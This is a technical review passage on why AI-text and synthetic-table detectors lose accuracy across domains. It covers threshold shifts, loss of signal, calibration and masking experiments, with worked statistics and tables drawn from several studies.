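A detector that loses accuracy in a new domain may no longer rank synthetic items above real ones. Or it may still rank them well but score all items higher or lower than before, so that its decision threshold no longer falls between the two classes. In the second case, moving the threshold can recover most of the accuracy without retraining, given suitable data from the new domain. An accuracy of 57% could result from either problem.

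### What a shift in scores does

Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed within each class, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for real items and 3 for synthetic ones. A threshold of 1.5, halfway between the means, labels 93% of items correctly. The AUC is $\Phi(3/\sqrt2)$, or 0.98.

If every score drops by 2 in a new domain, synthetic items average 1. The threshold of 1.5 is then half a standard deviation above their mean, so recall falls to 31%. If every score rises by 2 instead, real items average 2, and the detector flags 69% of them.

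| Domain | Mean, real | Mean, synthetic | AUC | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0 | 3 | 0.98 | 93% | 7% | 93% |
| All scores 2 lower | −2 | 1 | 0.98 | 31% | 0.02% | 65% |
| All scores 2 higher | 2 | 5 | 0.98 | 99.98% | 69% | 65% |
| Signal lost | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 7% | 7% | 50% |

Moving the threshold by 2 in the direction the scores shifted restores 93% accuracy in both shifted domains. In the last domain, no threshold gives more than 50% accuracy.

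The two classes' scores rarely shift by exactly the same amount, so a new domain usually causes both a misplaced threshold and some loss of signal. If the scores are roughly normal with equal spread, we can estimate from the AUC how much each contributes to the drop in accuracy. The AUC determines $d$, the gap between the class means in standard deviations, and the best possible accuracy on balanced data is $\Phi(d/2)$. Any shortfall below that is due to the threshold.

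### Good ranking and bad labels on local news

Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026) report a case much like the domain where all scores are 2 lower in *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*. They fine-tuned DistilBERT and RoBERTa on HC3 PLUS, which adds paraphrased, summarised and translated texts to HC3's question answers. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa on the more varied AI Text Detection Pile, which has human texts from Reddit, the web and HC3, and machine texts from GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-J and ChatGPT.

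For the test, the researchers took HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2022 and prompted Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma to each write a matching article as a reporter for a neighbourhood app. They collected the original human articles and cut every text at the first sentence end after 150 words, which left 1,199 human and 3,597 synthetic articles. They also used 2,000 human Wikipedia introductions and 2,000 written by GPT-3 Curie to test the RoBERTa trained on varied text.

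The table shows results at the default threshold of 0.5. Balanced accuracy, calculated here from the error counts, is the average of recall and the share of human texts that the detector did not flag.

| Detector and training data | Test texts | AUC | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, HC3 PLUS | Local news | 0.896 | 46% | 0.08% | 59% | 73% |
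| RoBERTa, HC3 PLUS | Local news | 0.806 | 99.7% | 43% | 89% | 78% |
| RoBERTa, varied text | Local news | 0.995 | 48% | 0.08% | 61% | 74% |
| RoBERTa, varied text | Wikipedia | 0.908 | 87% | 17% | 85% | 85% |

On local news, the RoBERTa detector trained on varied text gives the synthetic article the higher score in 99.5% of synthetic-human pairs (an AUC of 0.995), but it misses more than half of the synthetic articles. It flagged only one human article, so the threshold could have been much lower. That AUC corresponds to a best balanced accuracy of about 97%, and the detector got 74%, so nearly all of its failure comes from a misplaced threshold.

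DistilBERT made almost the same errors, including the single false accusation, but its AUC is only 0.896, so lowering its threshold would help much less. Error counts at one threshold don't show this difference between the two detectors.

The RoBERTa trained on question answers flagged 43% of the human articles. Its scores seem to have shifted upward, and its AUC of 0.806 shows that it also lost much of its ability to rank synthetic articles above human ones. The 57% of human articles it didn't flag scored below nearly every synthetic article, which accounts for about 0.57 of the AUC. The remaining 0.24 comes from the 43% of pairs that contain a flagged human article, so the synthetic article scores higher in only about 55% of those pairs. Raising the threshold would therefore remove false positives only slightly faster than correct detections. Halving the false positives would probably lose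 about four in ten detections.

This detector still has the highest accuracy on local news, 89%, because three quarters of the test articles are synthetic. Someone choosing by accuracy would pick the detector that is worst at ranking synthetic articles above real ones.

The failure on Wikipedia was different. The RoBERTa trained on varied text flagged 339 of 2,000 human introductions, about 17%, after flagging almost no human news. The generator changed along with the domain, which makes the recall and the AUC hard to interpret. But the false positive rate depends only on the human texts and the threshold, so the detector gives human encyclopedia prose higher scores than human news. Its balanced accuracy on Wikipedia, 85%, is already about as high as an AUC of 0.908 allows. A higher threshold would flag fewer human texts but miss more synthetic ones.

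### Which words moved the scores

Morloher and colleagues used SHAP to find which words most influenced RoBERTa's scores on 50 synthetic articles it had caught. "If", "interested" and "questions" were among the words that most raised the synthetic score. The generators tended to end articles like helpful assistants, inviting readers to get in touch. However, a prompt about a neighbourhood app encourages such endings, and the human articles were mostly national news, a mismatch the researchers list as a limitation.

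Names and other specific details made the detectors more likely to classify text as human-written. In one article about a fictional trial, an invented courthouse, judge and tourist made both DistilBERT and RoBERTa nearly certain that a person had written it. In a synthetic article that RoBERTa caught, a precise statistic about poverty still counted towards a human verdict.

These cues could explain the missed half of the synthetic news. An article full of names and without an assistant's sign-off would score low, even if it scored a little higher than most human articles. But this explanation is based on reading a few texts, and the researchers trained each detector from only one random seed.

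The evidence on Wikipedia is thinner. In one misclassified entry, the name "John" and the words "original" and "an" each slightly raised the score for machine writing. Morloher and colleagues suggest that the detector mistakes formal prose with little variation for synthetic text, but they didn't measure variation.

### Fixing the threshold in advance

Morloher and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold on held-out data from the training domain, since choosing it on the test articles would use labels that a real user lacks. Their method corrects a threshold that was already badly placed in the training domain, but it can't correct for a shift between domains, because the held-out data contains no information about the new one.

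Mady, Reschke and Schuller (2026), in *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators*, show how much error remains. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on HC3 PLUS and chose the threshold for each that gave the highest balanced accuracy on 11,678 held-out texts. This came to 0.72 for BERT and 0.76 for RoBERTa. They then froze both thresholds and tested on other corpora. Balanced accuracy on new question answers from HC3 PLUS was 98.3% for BERT and 99.5% for RoBERTa. On the English part of M4, it averaged 79.6% and 77.9%, with large differences between domains:

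| M4 domain | BERT: false positive rate | BERT: recall | RoBERTa: false positive rate | RoBERTa: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 9.9% | 84.7% | 51.6% | 89.3% |
| WikiHow | 6.6% | 68.1% | 49.2% | 79.3% |
| Reddit | 0.9% | 72.4% | 46.1% | 93.8% |
| arXiv abstracts | 41.5% | 80.2% | 0.0% | 84.6% |
| Peer reviews | 0.0% | 49.8% | 0.7% | 79.3% |

With one fixed threshold, RoBERTa flags about half of the human Wikipedia articles and none of the human abstracts, while BERT does nearly the reverse. Formality can't fully explain these errors, because the two detectors were trained on the same texts but flag different kinds of human writing.

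Keeping the threshold fixed gives a realistic measure of the damage, but it doesn't separate a misplaced threshold from a lost signal. RoBERTa's results on abstracts suggest that its threshold could be lower there. BERT's errors on abstracts are high for both classes, which suggests that its scores for the two classes overlap.

Mady and colleagues report that on a third corpus, the AI Text Detection Pile, RoBERTa had an AUC of 0.81 but an accuracy of only 53%. Labeling every text human would have been 74% accurate, so at least part of the loss in accuracy comes from the threshold.

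The position of the threshold also depends on the random seed. Mady and colleagues trained their best detector, a DeBERTa with added linguistic features, with five seeds. On M4, the share of human texts it correctly classified had a standard deviation of 4.6 points across seeds, compared with 1.0 for balanced accuracy. A different seed could therefore change the error rates that Morloher and colleagues found by several points, but hardly enough to explain a false positive rate of 43%.

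### Why zero-shot scores move too

A zero-shot detector's threshold also comes from a particular set of texts, and human writing varies a lot in how predictable it is to a language model. Formal or formulaic prose is fairly predictable, so its scores are closer to those of machine text.

*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that detection tools were particularly likely to flag literature reviews and misclassified up to about 8% of human-written manuscripts for some types of medical journal. Simple vocabulary also causes false positives. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a test by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. After the researchers used AI to reword the essays, the average fell to 11.6%.

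In *DivScore*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) report the clearest measurements from specialised fields. Their score divides one language model's uncertainty about a text by the cross-entropy between that model and a second one, and low values indicate machine writing. The table gives average scores before they adapted either model to medicine or law.

| Texts | Machine-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
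| Hospital notes | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Biomedical questions and answers | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Australian legal documents | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Legal questions and answers | 0.61 | 0.71 |

Human hospital notes score about the same as machine-written legal documents. For the legal documents, a sensible threshold would be 0.68, halfway between the human and machine averages, with lower scores flagged as machine-written. But human hospital notes average 0.63 with a standard deviation of 0.04, so if their scores are roughly normal, that threshold would flag about 89% of them. The score still separates human from machine-written hospital notes quite well, with an estimated AUC of 0.94. A threshold of 0.585 would flag only about 13% of the human notes and catch 87% of the machine-written ones.

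Formal human writing doesn't always get more machine-like scores. Basani and Chen (2025), in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, found that their detector gave human-written legal contracts the most human-like scores of the three kinds of text they compared. They suggest that contracts contain sharp peaks of unexpected information, which the detector can use because it measures how surprise varies along a text. The non-native writing in their comparison scored much like ordinary human text.

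Length moves scores as well, and domains such as social media posts and articles differ greatly in length. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out the effect for scores that average over tokens. If the human average stays the same, a shorter text gives a noisier score, and its standard deviation grows as $1/\sqrt n$. A threshold that was $z$ standard deviations above the human average at $n_0$ tokens is then only $z\sqrt{n/n_0}$ above it at $n$ tokens. The false positive rate becomes

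$$1-\Phi\!\left(z\sqrt{n/n_0}\right).$$

For a threshold set to give 1%, where $z$ is 2.33, this is 5% at half the original length and 12% at a quarter.

In tests on real text, a Binoculars threshold set for a 5% false positive rate at 200 tokens flagged 29.4% of 10-token human passages. A threshold on average log-probability erred in the opposite direction, flagging only 1.0%. A language model has little context at the start of a text, so it predicts those tokens less accurately, and short human passages get lower scores.

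Changing the benchmark has a similar effect. In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of eight zero-shot detectors to flag at most 5% of human texts from one benchmark. On human texts from another, DetectRL-X, the false positive rates ranged from 3.9% to 30.2%. Their own detector was among the steadier ones, at 7.0%. It sums how much earlier context helps a model predict each token, relative to the amount expected under the model, and divides the sum by its expected spread. When they divided by the number of tokens instead, the rate rose to 11.9%, so how a score is scaled affects how well its threshold transfers.

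### Resetting the threshold and what it costs

The remedy is to choose the threshold again with data from the target domain. Finding the most accurate threshold requires labelled human and generated texts, but limiting false accusations requires only human texts. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) sets the threshold in each domain of the RAID benchmark so that at most 5% of the human texts score above it.

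*Reliably Bounding False Positives* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses a refinement called conformal prediction, which guarantees a limit on the average false positive rate. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning the new human text could equally well have been one of the calibration texts.

This assumption also determines the minimum amount of data. If there are $m$ human scores, a new one is equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ places in the ranking, so its chance of ranking highest is $1/(m+1)$. For that chance to be 1% or less, $m$ has to be at least 99.

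With so few texts, the threshold is the highest human score, which varies a lot from sample to sample. Janga and Zhan drew 200 calibration sets of each size from simulated scores and measured the false positive rate each set produced.

| Human texts used | False positive rate, middle 95% of draws |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02% to 3.71% |
| 200 | 0.09% to 2.40% |
| 500 | 0.28% to 2.15% |
| 1,000 | 0.52% to 1.78% |
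| 2,000 | 0.64% to 1.37% |

The average false positive rate is close to 1% at every calibration set size, but a user has only one calibration set. A teacher who calibrates on 100 old essays could get a threshold that flags almost no honest students or one that flags nearly 4% of them. With 1,000 texts, the rate would probably be within a factor of two of the target.

*IdeaLens* (2026) applies a stricter standard, setting a threshold only where at least 25 false positives would be expected. A 1% false positive rate therefore requires at least 2,500 human texts. The study has 80,000, with 10,000 in each format, which is enough to set a separate threshold for each one.

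Separate thresholds matter because a pooled one can give the right false positive rate on average but the wrong rate in every domain. Janga and Zhan calibrated log-probability on a mixture of Wikipedia, news and product reviews, aiming for a 5% false positive rate on 50-token passages. The rate was 4.9% overall, but 13.2% on Wikipedia and 0.8% on news. A threshold for each domain fixes this if the user knows which domain a text belongs to and has enough human writing from it. Texts from before chatbots can supply that writing, since they are safely human, but a new kind of document won't have any.

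Resetting the threshold can also lower recall a lot. NTS, one of the detectors Tang and colleagues tested, caught 57% of the synthetic texts in DetectRL-X with its old threshold while flagging 24% of the human ones. With the threshold reset to hold the false positive rate to 5%, it caught only 20% of the synthetic texts.

A high AUC doesn't rule out a lost signal. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Binoculars had an AUC of 0.90 on biomedical answers written by DeepSeek-R1, but it caught none of them at a false positive rate of 0.1%. *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, a University of Waterloo thesis, found the same pattern with newer models and warns that many tests at such low rates use too few texts to be reliable. Chen and colleagues had 1,000 human texts per dataset, so a rate of 0.1% allowed one false positive.

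A detector with a very wide gap between the classes avoids most of these problems because many thresholds work. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested Pangram, a commercial detector, on six genres from novels to résumés. Pangram's AUC was never below 0.997, and its error rates stayed low under several ways of choosing the threshold. Its training data is private and may include these genres, so this is not a clean test of transfer. On the same passages, an open RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2 text had AUCs between 0.40 and 0.78, and it became useless when the researchers allowed few false positives.

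### Why no threshold helps when the AUC is 0.5

If real and synthetic items have the same distribution of scores, the same share of each scores above any threshold. Recall then equals the false positive rate, and accuracy on balanced data is 50% at every threshold.

A detector with an AUC of 0.5 can still separate some synthetic items from real ones. For example, if real items score around 0 and synthetic items split evenly between −3 and 3, the AUC is 0.5, but a threshold of 1.5 gives about 70% accuracy because it catches the synthetic items near 3. So it is worth checking recall and the false positive rate at several thresholds before giving up on a detector.

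Zhou and Zhan (2026), in *CrisisFake*, ran such a check on 12,000 short posts about disasters. Half were human posts, some of them lightly proofread by a language model, and half were synthetic. They tested 14 combinations of detection method and language model, and the AUCs ranged from 0.40 to 0.52. They then reset each threshold using 6,000 posts about other disasters, aiming for a 5% false positive rate. The best recall was 3.6%, with 5.5% of human posts flagged. Thresholds chosen to balance the two kinds of error did no better. One combination caught 99.7% of the synthetic posts but also flagged 99.8% of the human ones.

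Changing how OSM-Det, a detector made for social media, ranked posts did help. It had an AUC of 0.52 on these posts, and resetting its threshold gave 10.4% recall at a 6.7% false positive rate. When Zhou and Zhan trained a new output layer on posts about other disasters, the AUC rose to 0.82. However, some of that gain came from superficial cues such as retweet markers and web links. In a version of the test comparing only original human posts with plain synthetic ones, removing those cues lowered the AUC from 0.73 to 0.59.

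Both kinds of failure can occur in the same domain. On Australian legal documents, Binoculars had an AUC of 0.98 when DeepSeek-V3 wrote the synthetic texts, 0.57 for o3-mini and 0.38 for GPT-4o. A new threshold could help detect DeepSeek-V3's texts but not those of the other two models.

For tables, the threshold explains only a small part of the failure. On unseen tables, Kindji and colleagues' datum-wise transformer got 59% accuracy at the default threshold and, based on its AUC, could have reached about 62% with the best one. The flat-text transformer got 52% and could have reached about 57%. When the unseen tables came from another subject area, even the best threshold would probably have given no more than about 51%.

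## What changes when column names are hidden or inputs are perturbed?

Hiding column names and adding noise to the training data barely helps a table detector in a new subject area. When Kindji and colleagues tried both together, the largest gain was a rise in AUC from 0.50 to 0.55. Text detectors that used only measurements of style, grammar and predictability transferred worse than RoBERTa, which used the full text.

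Hiding column names or perturbing inputs is meant to remove shortcuts, which should force the detector to use whatever cues the domains share. In the earlier two-cue example, ignoring the shortcut raised the AUC in the new domain from 0.53 to 0.64 but lowered it in the source domain from 0.93 to 0.64. So if hiding a cue works for the expected reason, the score should rise in the new domain and fall or stay about the same in the source domain.

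Researchers perturb either the training data, which changes what a detector learns, or only the test data, which shows how much a trained detector's accuracy depends on whatever was changed. A detector can benefit from perturbed training data and still do badly on perturbed test data.

### Generic column names and noisy rows

Kindji and colleagues plotted the internal representations of their datum-wise detector after training it on one subject area, and the rows formed a separate cluster for each table. They concluded that the detector relied heavily on the characteristics of individual tables, so they tried two ways to discourage this.

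They replaced every column name with a generic label, such as feature_1 or feature_2. They also replaced 20% of the synthetic rows in each source table with noisy versions, which kept the numbers of real and synthetic rows equal. Kindji and colleagues give the recipe for the noise, which changes a random subset of the values:

- A category becomes "???", a random string of 3 to 10 characters taken from the column's categories, or an existing category with its letters shuffled.
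- A number becomes a random draw in which every value between the column's minimum and maximum is equally likely.

Here is an invented synthetic row in the style of the Bank Marketing table:

| Version | Row |
|---|---|
| Original | `job:student, marital:single, education:tertiary, housing:yes, balance:1506` |
| Names hidden | `feature_1:student, feature_2:single, feature_3:tertiary, feature_4:yes, feature_5:1506` |
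| Names hidden, noise added | `feature_1:???, feature_2:vcdredio, feature_3:tertiary, feature_4:osynne, feature_5:61840` |

In the last version, "vcdredio" is "divorced" with its letters shuffled, and "osynne" is a random string of letters from "yes" and "no". The noise uses letters that occur in the column because the detector reads individual characters. The target tables also have generic column names but no noise.

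The table compares the AUCs on the target domains with those for unaltered tables.

| Trained on | Tested on | Unaltered tables | Names hidden, noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | Finance | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Social | Science | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Finance | Social | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Finance | Science | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Science | Social | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Science | Finance | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The average AUC rises from 0.49 to 0.51. Even the best result, an AUC of 0.55, is of little practical use, because it allows an accuracy of only about 54% if the scores are roughly normal. Kindji and colleagues call the gain modest and say the strategy may improve transfer, and the results don't support a much stronger claim.

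The rise to 0.55 is too large to come from chance variation in the test rows, but, as with the unaltered tables, it could come from a lucky training run. It could also come from one or two tables, since MiniBooNE and Higgs supply 71% of the Science rows.

### Noise as a new shortcut

The experiment's design is flawed because only synthetic rows contain noise. A detector can learn that "???" or a nonsense word means "synthetic" and be right every time without learning anything about the generators.

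Suppose a share $q$ of the synthetic rows are noisy and the detector recognises all of them. For the remaining synthetic rows, let $A$ be the probability that one scores higher than a real row. The AUC on data with this noise is then

$$\text{AUC}=q+(1-q)A.$$

With $q=0.2$ and $A=0.5$, the AUC is 0.60, even though the detector does no better than chance on ordinary synthetic rows. The AUC rises to 0.73 with $A=0.66$, the datum-wise detector's score on Black Friday alone.

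Kindji and colleagues report that combining generic column names with noise worked best both in the source domain and outside it. The better source score would be surprising if these changes only removed a shortcut. Hiding names might have reduced overfitting, but the noise is a simpler explanation if the source test rows also contained it. They don't say whether those rows contained noise, and they don't publish the source scores.

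The scores on the target domains don't have this problem, because the target tables contain no noise. The four generators choose each category from the table's existing list, so they never produce "???" or a shuffled word. If anything, a detector that looks for nonsense words should do worse on these tables.

Transfer from Finance to Science may have improved because of how the noisy numbers are written. Of the 114 columns in the Science tables, 105 are numerical, so a detector has to rely mostly on numbers there. If the random draws had more decimal places than the real values, the detector would have learned to treat excess precision as a sign of synthetic data. Generators can make the same formatting error, so this cue might transfer. But this is a guess, since Kindji and colleagues don't say how they rounded the draws.

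They describe the random numbers as "maintaining the overall data distribution", but uniform draws preserve only the range. If account balances run from 0 to 100,000 and 95% of them are below 5,000, a uniform draw will be above 5,000 about 95% of the time. Such values are much easier to spot than a well-tuned generator's errors.

A better design would add the same noise to 20% of the real rows. The noise would then not indicate whether a row is synthetic, so the detector would have to learn to ignore it.

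Kindji and colleagues also tested generic names and noise separately, but they published only the combined results, so we can't attribute the 0.55 to hiding the names. The noise could account for all of it, or one change could have helped while the other hurt. Publishing the results for all four versions (neither change, each one alone, and both) would show the effect of each change, and they have apparently already run the experiments.

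### What generic names leave in place

Generic column names don't fully hide which table a row came from. The job "Craft-repair" still identifies a row as coming from Adult, and a column named feature_51 identifies it as coming from MiniBooNE, the only one of the 14 tables with that many columns. Kindji and colleagues also point out that a detector can recognise a table from its mix of column types. They don't report how accurately their probe identified tables after they hid the names, so it isn't clear how much information about the table hiding them removed.

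Replacing column names with numbered ones might add a cue. Column order doesn't affect the datum-wise detector, but if the numbers follow that order, the names would reveal each column's position. Rearranging the columns before renaming them would then change the detector's input. Giving every column the same label would avoid this problem.

Hiding column names also worsens another of the detector's weaknesses. Kindji and colleagues list ambiguous names as a limitation, since the same name or abbreviation can mean different things in different tables. Generic names make every column ambiguous in this way. The researchers suggest giving the detector a description of the table's context, but this may not be enough by itself, as TaBERT had one and still scored only 0.51 on unseen tables.

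Column names can also carry information useful on an unfamiliar table. A value of 240 is impossible in a column called "age" but unremarkable in one called "weight". If the names are hidden, a detector can no longer use the plausible range of ages to judge the value.

*Beyond Row-Level Prediction* (2026) measures the effect of hiding column names on a different task, table discovery, which means finding related tables in a large collection. It argues that column names are "not merely shortcuts" in this task, because they are normally available and often say what a column means. Hiding them did the most harm when a method had little other information. Replacing them with positional names halved one score, from 0.58 to 0.29, for a method that uses only column names and data types. A method that also uses metadata about the contents lost only 0.02 on the same measure, though it started from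 just 0.28.

### Giving a language model more information

Slokom and colleagues added information at test time instead of removing it. In half of the planned trials, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash summary statistics for the full table as well as the usual 20 rows. Official agencies often release such statistics with their data.

The table shows the lower of Gemini's accuracy on real samples and its accuracy on synthetic ones.

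| Table | Generator | Rows only | Rows and statistics | Trials in each condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | CTGAN | 100% | 100% | 12 and 12 |
| Adult | TVAE | 100% | 100% | 11 and 11 |
| ACS Census | CTGAN | 100% | 0% | 9 and 10 |
| ACS Census | TVAE | 100% | 25% | 9 and 9 |
| ACS Census | Gaussian copula | 100% | 100% | 8 and 9 |

There were very few trials, but the collapse on CTGAN's version of ACS Census is probably real. If the statistics made no difference and about half of the samples were synthetic, a split this extreme would occur less than 1% of the time. However, all the samples came from one synthetic table, so the result might not hold for another CTGAN table.

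Slokom and colleagues suggest that the statistics mislead Gemini when the synthetic table's columns closely match the real ones. This is plausible, because realistic averages could look like evidence of real data, but it doesn't fit their logistic regression results well. Logistic regression had the most trouble telling Gaussian copula rows from real ones, with an accuracy of 0.542, compared with 0.566 for CTGAN and 0.659 for TVAE. If similarity to the real table were the problem, the copula rows should have fooled Gemini too, but they didn't.

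The two human annotators also judged samples with and without the statistics. On CTGAN's version of Adult, one annotator's score fell from 50% to 33% with the statistics, while the other's rose from 60% to 100%. Each annotator saw the same ten samples twice, first without the statistics and then with them, so the second look might have helped regardless of the statistics.

Gemini always saw the column names in these experiments, so they don't show the effect of hiding them. That effect would probably depend on the table. In Adult, "Husband" next to "Never-married" is a contradiction even without column names, but a code of 3 in an unnamed ACS Census column could be a marital status or a type of employer. Hiding the names should therefore hurt detection far more on ACS Census than on Adult.

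Generic column names could also make a famous public table harder for a model to recognise. Slokom and colleagues found signs in about 12% of Llama 3.1 8B's explanations that it had recognised the Adult dataset. This might partly explain why it labelled almost every Adult sample as real.

It is also unclear how much Gemini relied on the match between education levels and their numbers. Slokom and colleagues call mismatches Gemini's primary cue for synthetic data, but their count of themes in its explanations lists this cue in only 2% of its 50 verdicts, or one verdict. The count is probably wrong, because some of Gemini's other percentages, such as 1.8%, are impossible with 50 verdicts. That leaves only examples as evidence for their claim.

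### What TAB-AUDIT would lose without labels

Hiding labels would seem to hurt a detector most if it compares a table's labels with its numbers. *TAB-AUDIT* presents such a detector for scientific papers. Its dataset contains 1,012 recent human-written papers on natural-language processing and 976 papers on similar topics that GPT-4o fabricated, with invented results. Three doctoral students who judged 50 of the tables had a combined AUC of only 0.66.

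The detector works in four steps:

1. It makes a copy of each table with the numbers masked, leaving the title, headers and row labels.
2. It makes another copy with only the numbers, split into single digits, so that 12.34 becomes "1 2 . 3 4".
3. An existing language model, called the observer, calculates the perplexity of each copy.
4. A classifier combines these perplexities with other features, using the median over all the tables in a paper.

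The feature that the team presents as central is the mismatch between the two perplexities. If $P_{\text{digits}}$ is the perplexity of the numbers and $P_{\text{labels}}$ that of the labels, the mismatch is

$$f=\log\left(1+P_{\text{digits}}-P_{\text{labels}}\right)$$

whenever the numbers have the higher perplexity. Perplexities of 20 and 8, for example, give $\log 13$, or about 2.6. The team's hypothesis is that a language model can easily imitate the labels of a results table but has trouble inventing numbers that fit them.

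*TAB-AUDIT* also tested each group of features on its own with a logistic regression classifier. The table shows AUCs for three observers on papers fabricated by GPT-4o.

| Features | GPT-2 | Llama | Qwen | Needs labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | 0.637 | 0.756 | 0.794 | Yes |
| Perplexity of the labels | 0.850 | 0.838 | 0.853 | Yes |
| Perplexity of the digits | 0.890 | 0.863 | 0.869 | No |
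| Digit and precision statistics | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.950 | No |
| Table structure | 0.963 | 0.963 | 0.963 | No |
| All features | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.984 | Partly |

Mismatch is the weakest of these features on its own, and structure, which includes the number of rows and columns, is the strongest. If every label became generic, the perplexity of the labels would be nearly the same for all tables, and the mismatch would mostly depend on the perplexity of the digits. The detector would then lose its two weakest groups of features, and its AUC on GPT-4o's papers would probably fall by no more than two or three points.

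Many of the remaining cues come from how people report experiments. In human tables, one number in a row is more often the difference between two others, such as the improvement over a baseline. Human tables also average 1.6 decimal places, compared with 1.0 for GPT-4o's, and repeat values less often.

Hiding column names could hurt detectors more when the generator changes, because they would depend even more on structural and numerical features. The team also tested the detectors on papers fabricated by GPT-5.2, all from the same field. With GPT-2 as the observer, logistic regression on the four perplexity features alone scored 0.884 on GPT-4o's papers and 0.855 on GPT-5.2's. With all the features, it scored 0.986 and 0.825. The structural and numerical features therefore raised the score by ten points on the familiar generator but lowered it by three on the new one. They behaved like shortcuts,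 perhaps because GPT-4o's tables had a typical size and shape that GPT-5.2's didn't share.

A random forest did better with the same features, scoring 0.883 on GPT-5.2's papers. But with a threshold chosen to flag about 5% of human papers, its recall fell from 93% on GPT-4o's papers to 22% on GPT-5.2's.

*TAB-AUDIT* also ran the random forest on 1,469 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The forest flagged 17 (1.2%). Nobody knows whether any of these papers contain fabricated tables. But the threshold was meant to flag about 5% of human papers, so human papers from this source seem to score lower than those used to set it.

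### Text detectors that ignore the subject

In text, the names and topic words that vary between domains are the equivalent of column names, and masking them may affect detection. Morloher and colleagues found that invented names made their detectors more likely to classify synthetic news as human. Replacing every name with a placeholder in both training and test texts would remove that cue, but it could also make human articles look more synthetic, since names help detectors classify those as human too.

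Another way to remove a text's topic is to give the detector only measurements of the text. Baidya and colleagues do this with two feature sets, one with 22 features and one with more than 60. The larger set also measures grammar, through the frequencies of parts of speech and common function words and the depth of the grammatical structure. None of the features records the topic, although the perplexity scores in the larger set can depend on it indirectly.

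Comparing the same type of classifier on both sets shows what the additional features contribute. The table gives their AUCs and, for comparison, that of RoBERTa, which reads the full text.

| Detector | HC3 to HC3 | HC3 to ELI5 | ELI5 to ELI5 | ELI5 to HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 22 features | 0.888 | 0.741 | 0.845 | 0.743 |
| Logistic regression, 60+ features | 0.972 | 0.673 | 0.945 | 0.735 |
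| Random forest, 22 features | 0.977 | 0.783 | 0.962 | 0.634 |
| Random forest, 60+ features | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.993 | 0.885 |
| RoBERTa, full text | 0.999 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.966 |

None of the feature-based detectors transfers as well as RoBERTa, so ignoring a text's topic isn't enough to make a detector work across domains. Style varies between domains too. Pudasaini and colleagues found that several style cues, such as the number of discourse markers, reversed direction between corpora.

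The additional features made the random forest much better at transfer and the logistic regression slightly worse, although both improved on their own corpus. This is possibly because a logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, so an unusually large value in the new corpus can dominate the score, whereas a tree only checks whether the value is above some cut-off. The second random forest also had 300 trees instead of 100, which may account for some of its improvement.

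These results are limited as a test of hiding the subject. HC3 and ELI5 differ in generator but overlap heavily in subject, so topic words may have done little harm to begin with. RoBERTa also differs from the other detectors in much more than its access to topic words. A more direct test would train the same encoder twice, once on original texts and once on masked ones, and test both on a distant domain such as news.

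Masking might also leave a detector with too little information. Zhou and Zhan's detector for disaster posts scored much lower once they removed superficial cues, though the lower score better measured how well it could use the language itself.

### Rewritten text at test time

In a separate experiment, Baidya and colleagues tested the five HC3-trained encoders on rewritten text, without retraining them. They had a small language model rewrite 200 machine-written answers from each corpus, lightly and then heavily, and compared each version with the same 200 human answers. The table gives the detectors' AUCs.

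| Detector | HC3, original | HC3, light | HC3, heavy | ELI5, original | ELI5, light | ELI5, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.964 | 0.975 | 0.879 | 0.953 | 0.995 | 0.899 |
| RoBERTa | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.962 | 0.944 | 0.970 | 0.876 |
| ELECTRA | 0.942 | 0.965 | 0.857 | 0.954 | 0.985 | 0.897 |
| DistilBERT | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.857 | 0.946 | 0.952 | 0.871 |
| DeBERTa | 0.885 | 0.923 | 0.900 | 0.525 | 0.594 | 0.589 |

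With 200 texts of each kind, an AUC near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.01, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 could be chance. Light rewriting mostly made the texts slightly easier to detect, which Baidya and colleagues attribute to extra traces left by the rewriting model. DistilBERT's AUC on HC3 fell from 0.990 to 0.951, although they write that light rewriting never lowered the AUC.

Heavy rewriting lowered AUC by 3 to 13 points for every detector except DeBERTa. It lowered AUC more than a change of corpus did for some detectors and less for others. RoBERTa lost about 3 points on HC3 from heavy rewriting and about 5 from moving to the original ELI5 answers, while BERT lost about 8 from heavy rewriting and only 1 from moving to ELI5. The two effects also don't combine consistently. Heavy rewriting lowered RoBERTa's AUC more on ELI5 than on HC3, but it lowered the AUC of BERT, ELECTRA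 and DistilBERT less on ELI5.

Rewriting changes only the machine-written answers, so the scores of human texts and the false positive rate stay the same. A new domain can change the scores of both human and machine texts. RoBERTa gave human answers an average score of 0.08 on HC3 but 0.48 on ELI5, where it still caught 99% of the unrewritten machine answers. Checking only recall would miss that the detector had become far more likely to label human answers as machine-written.

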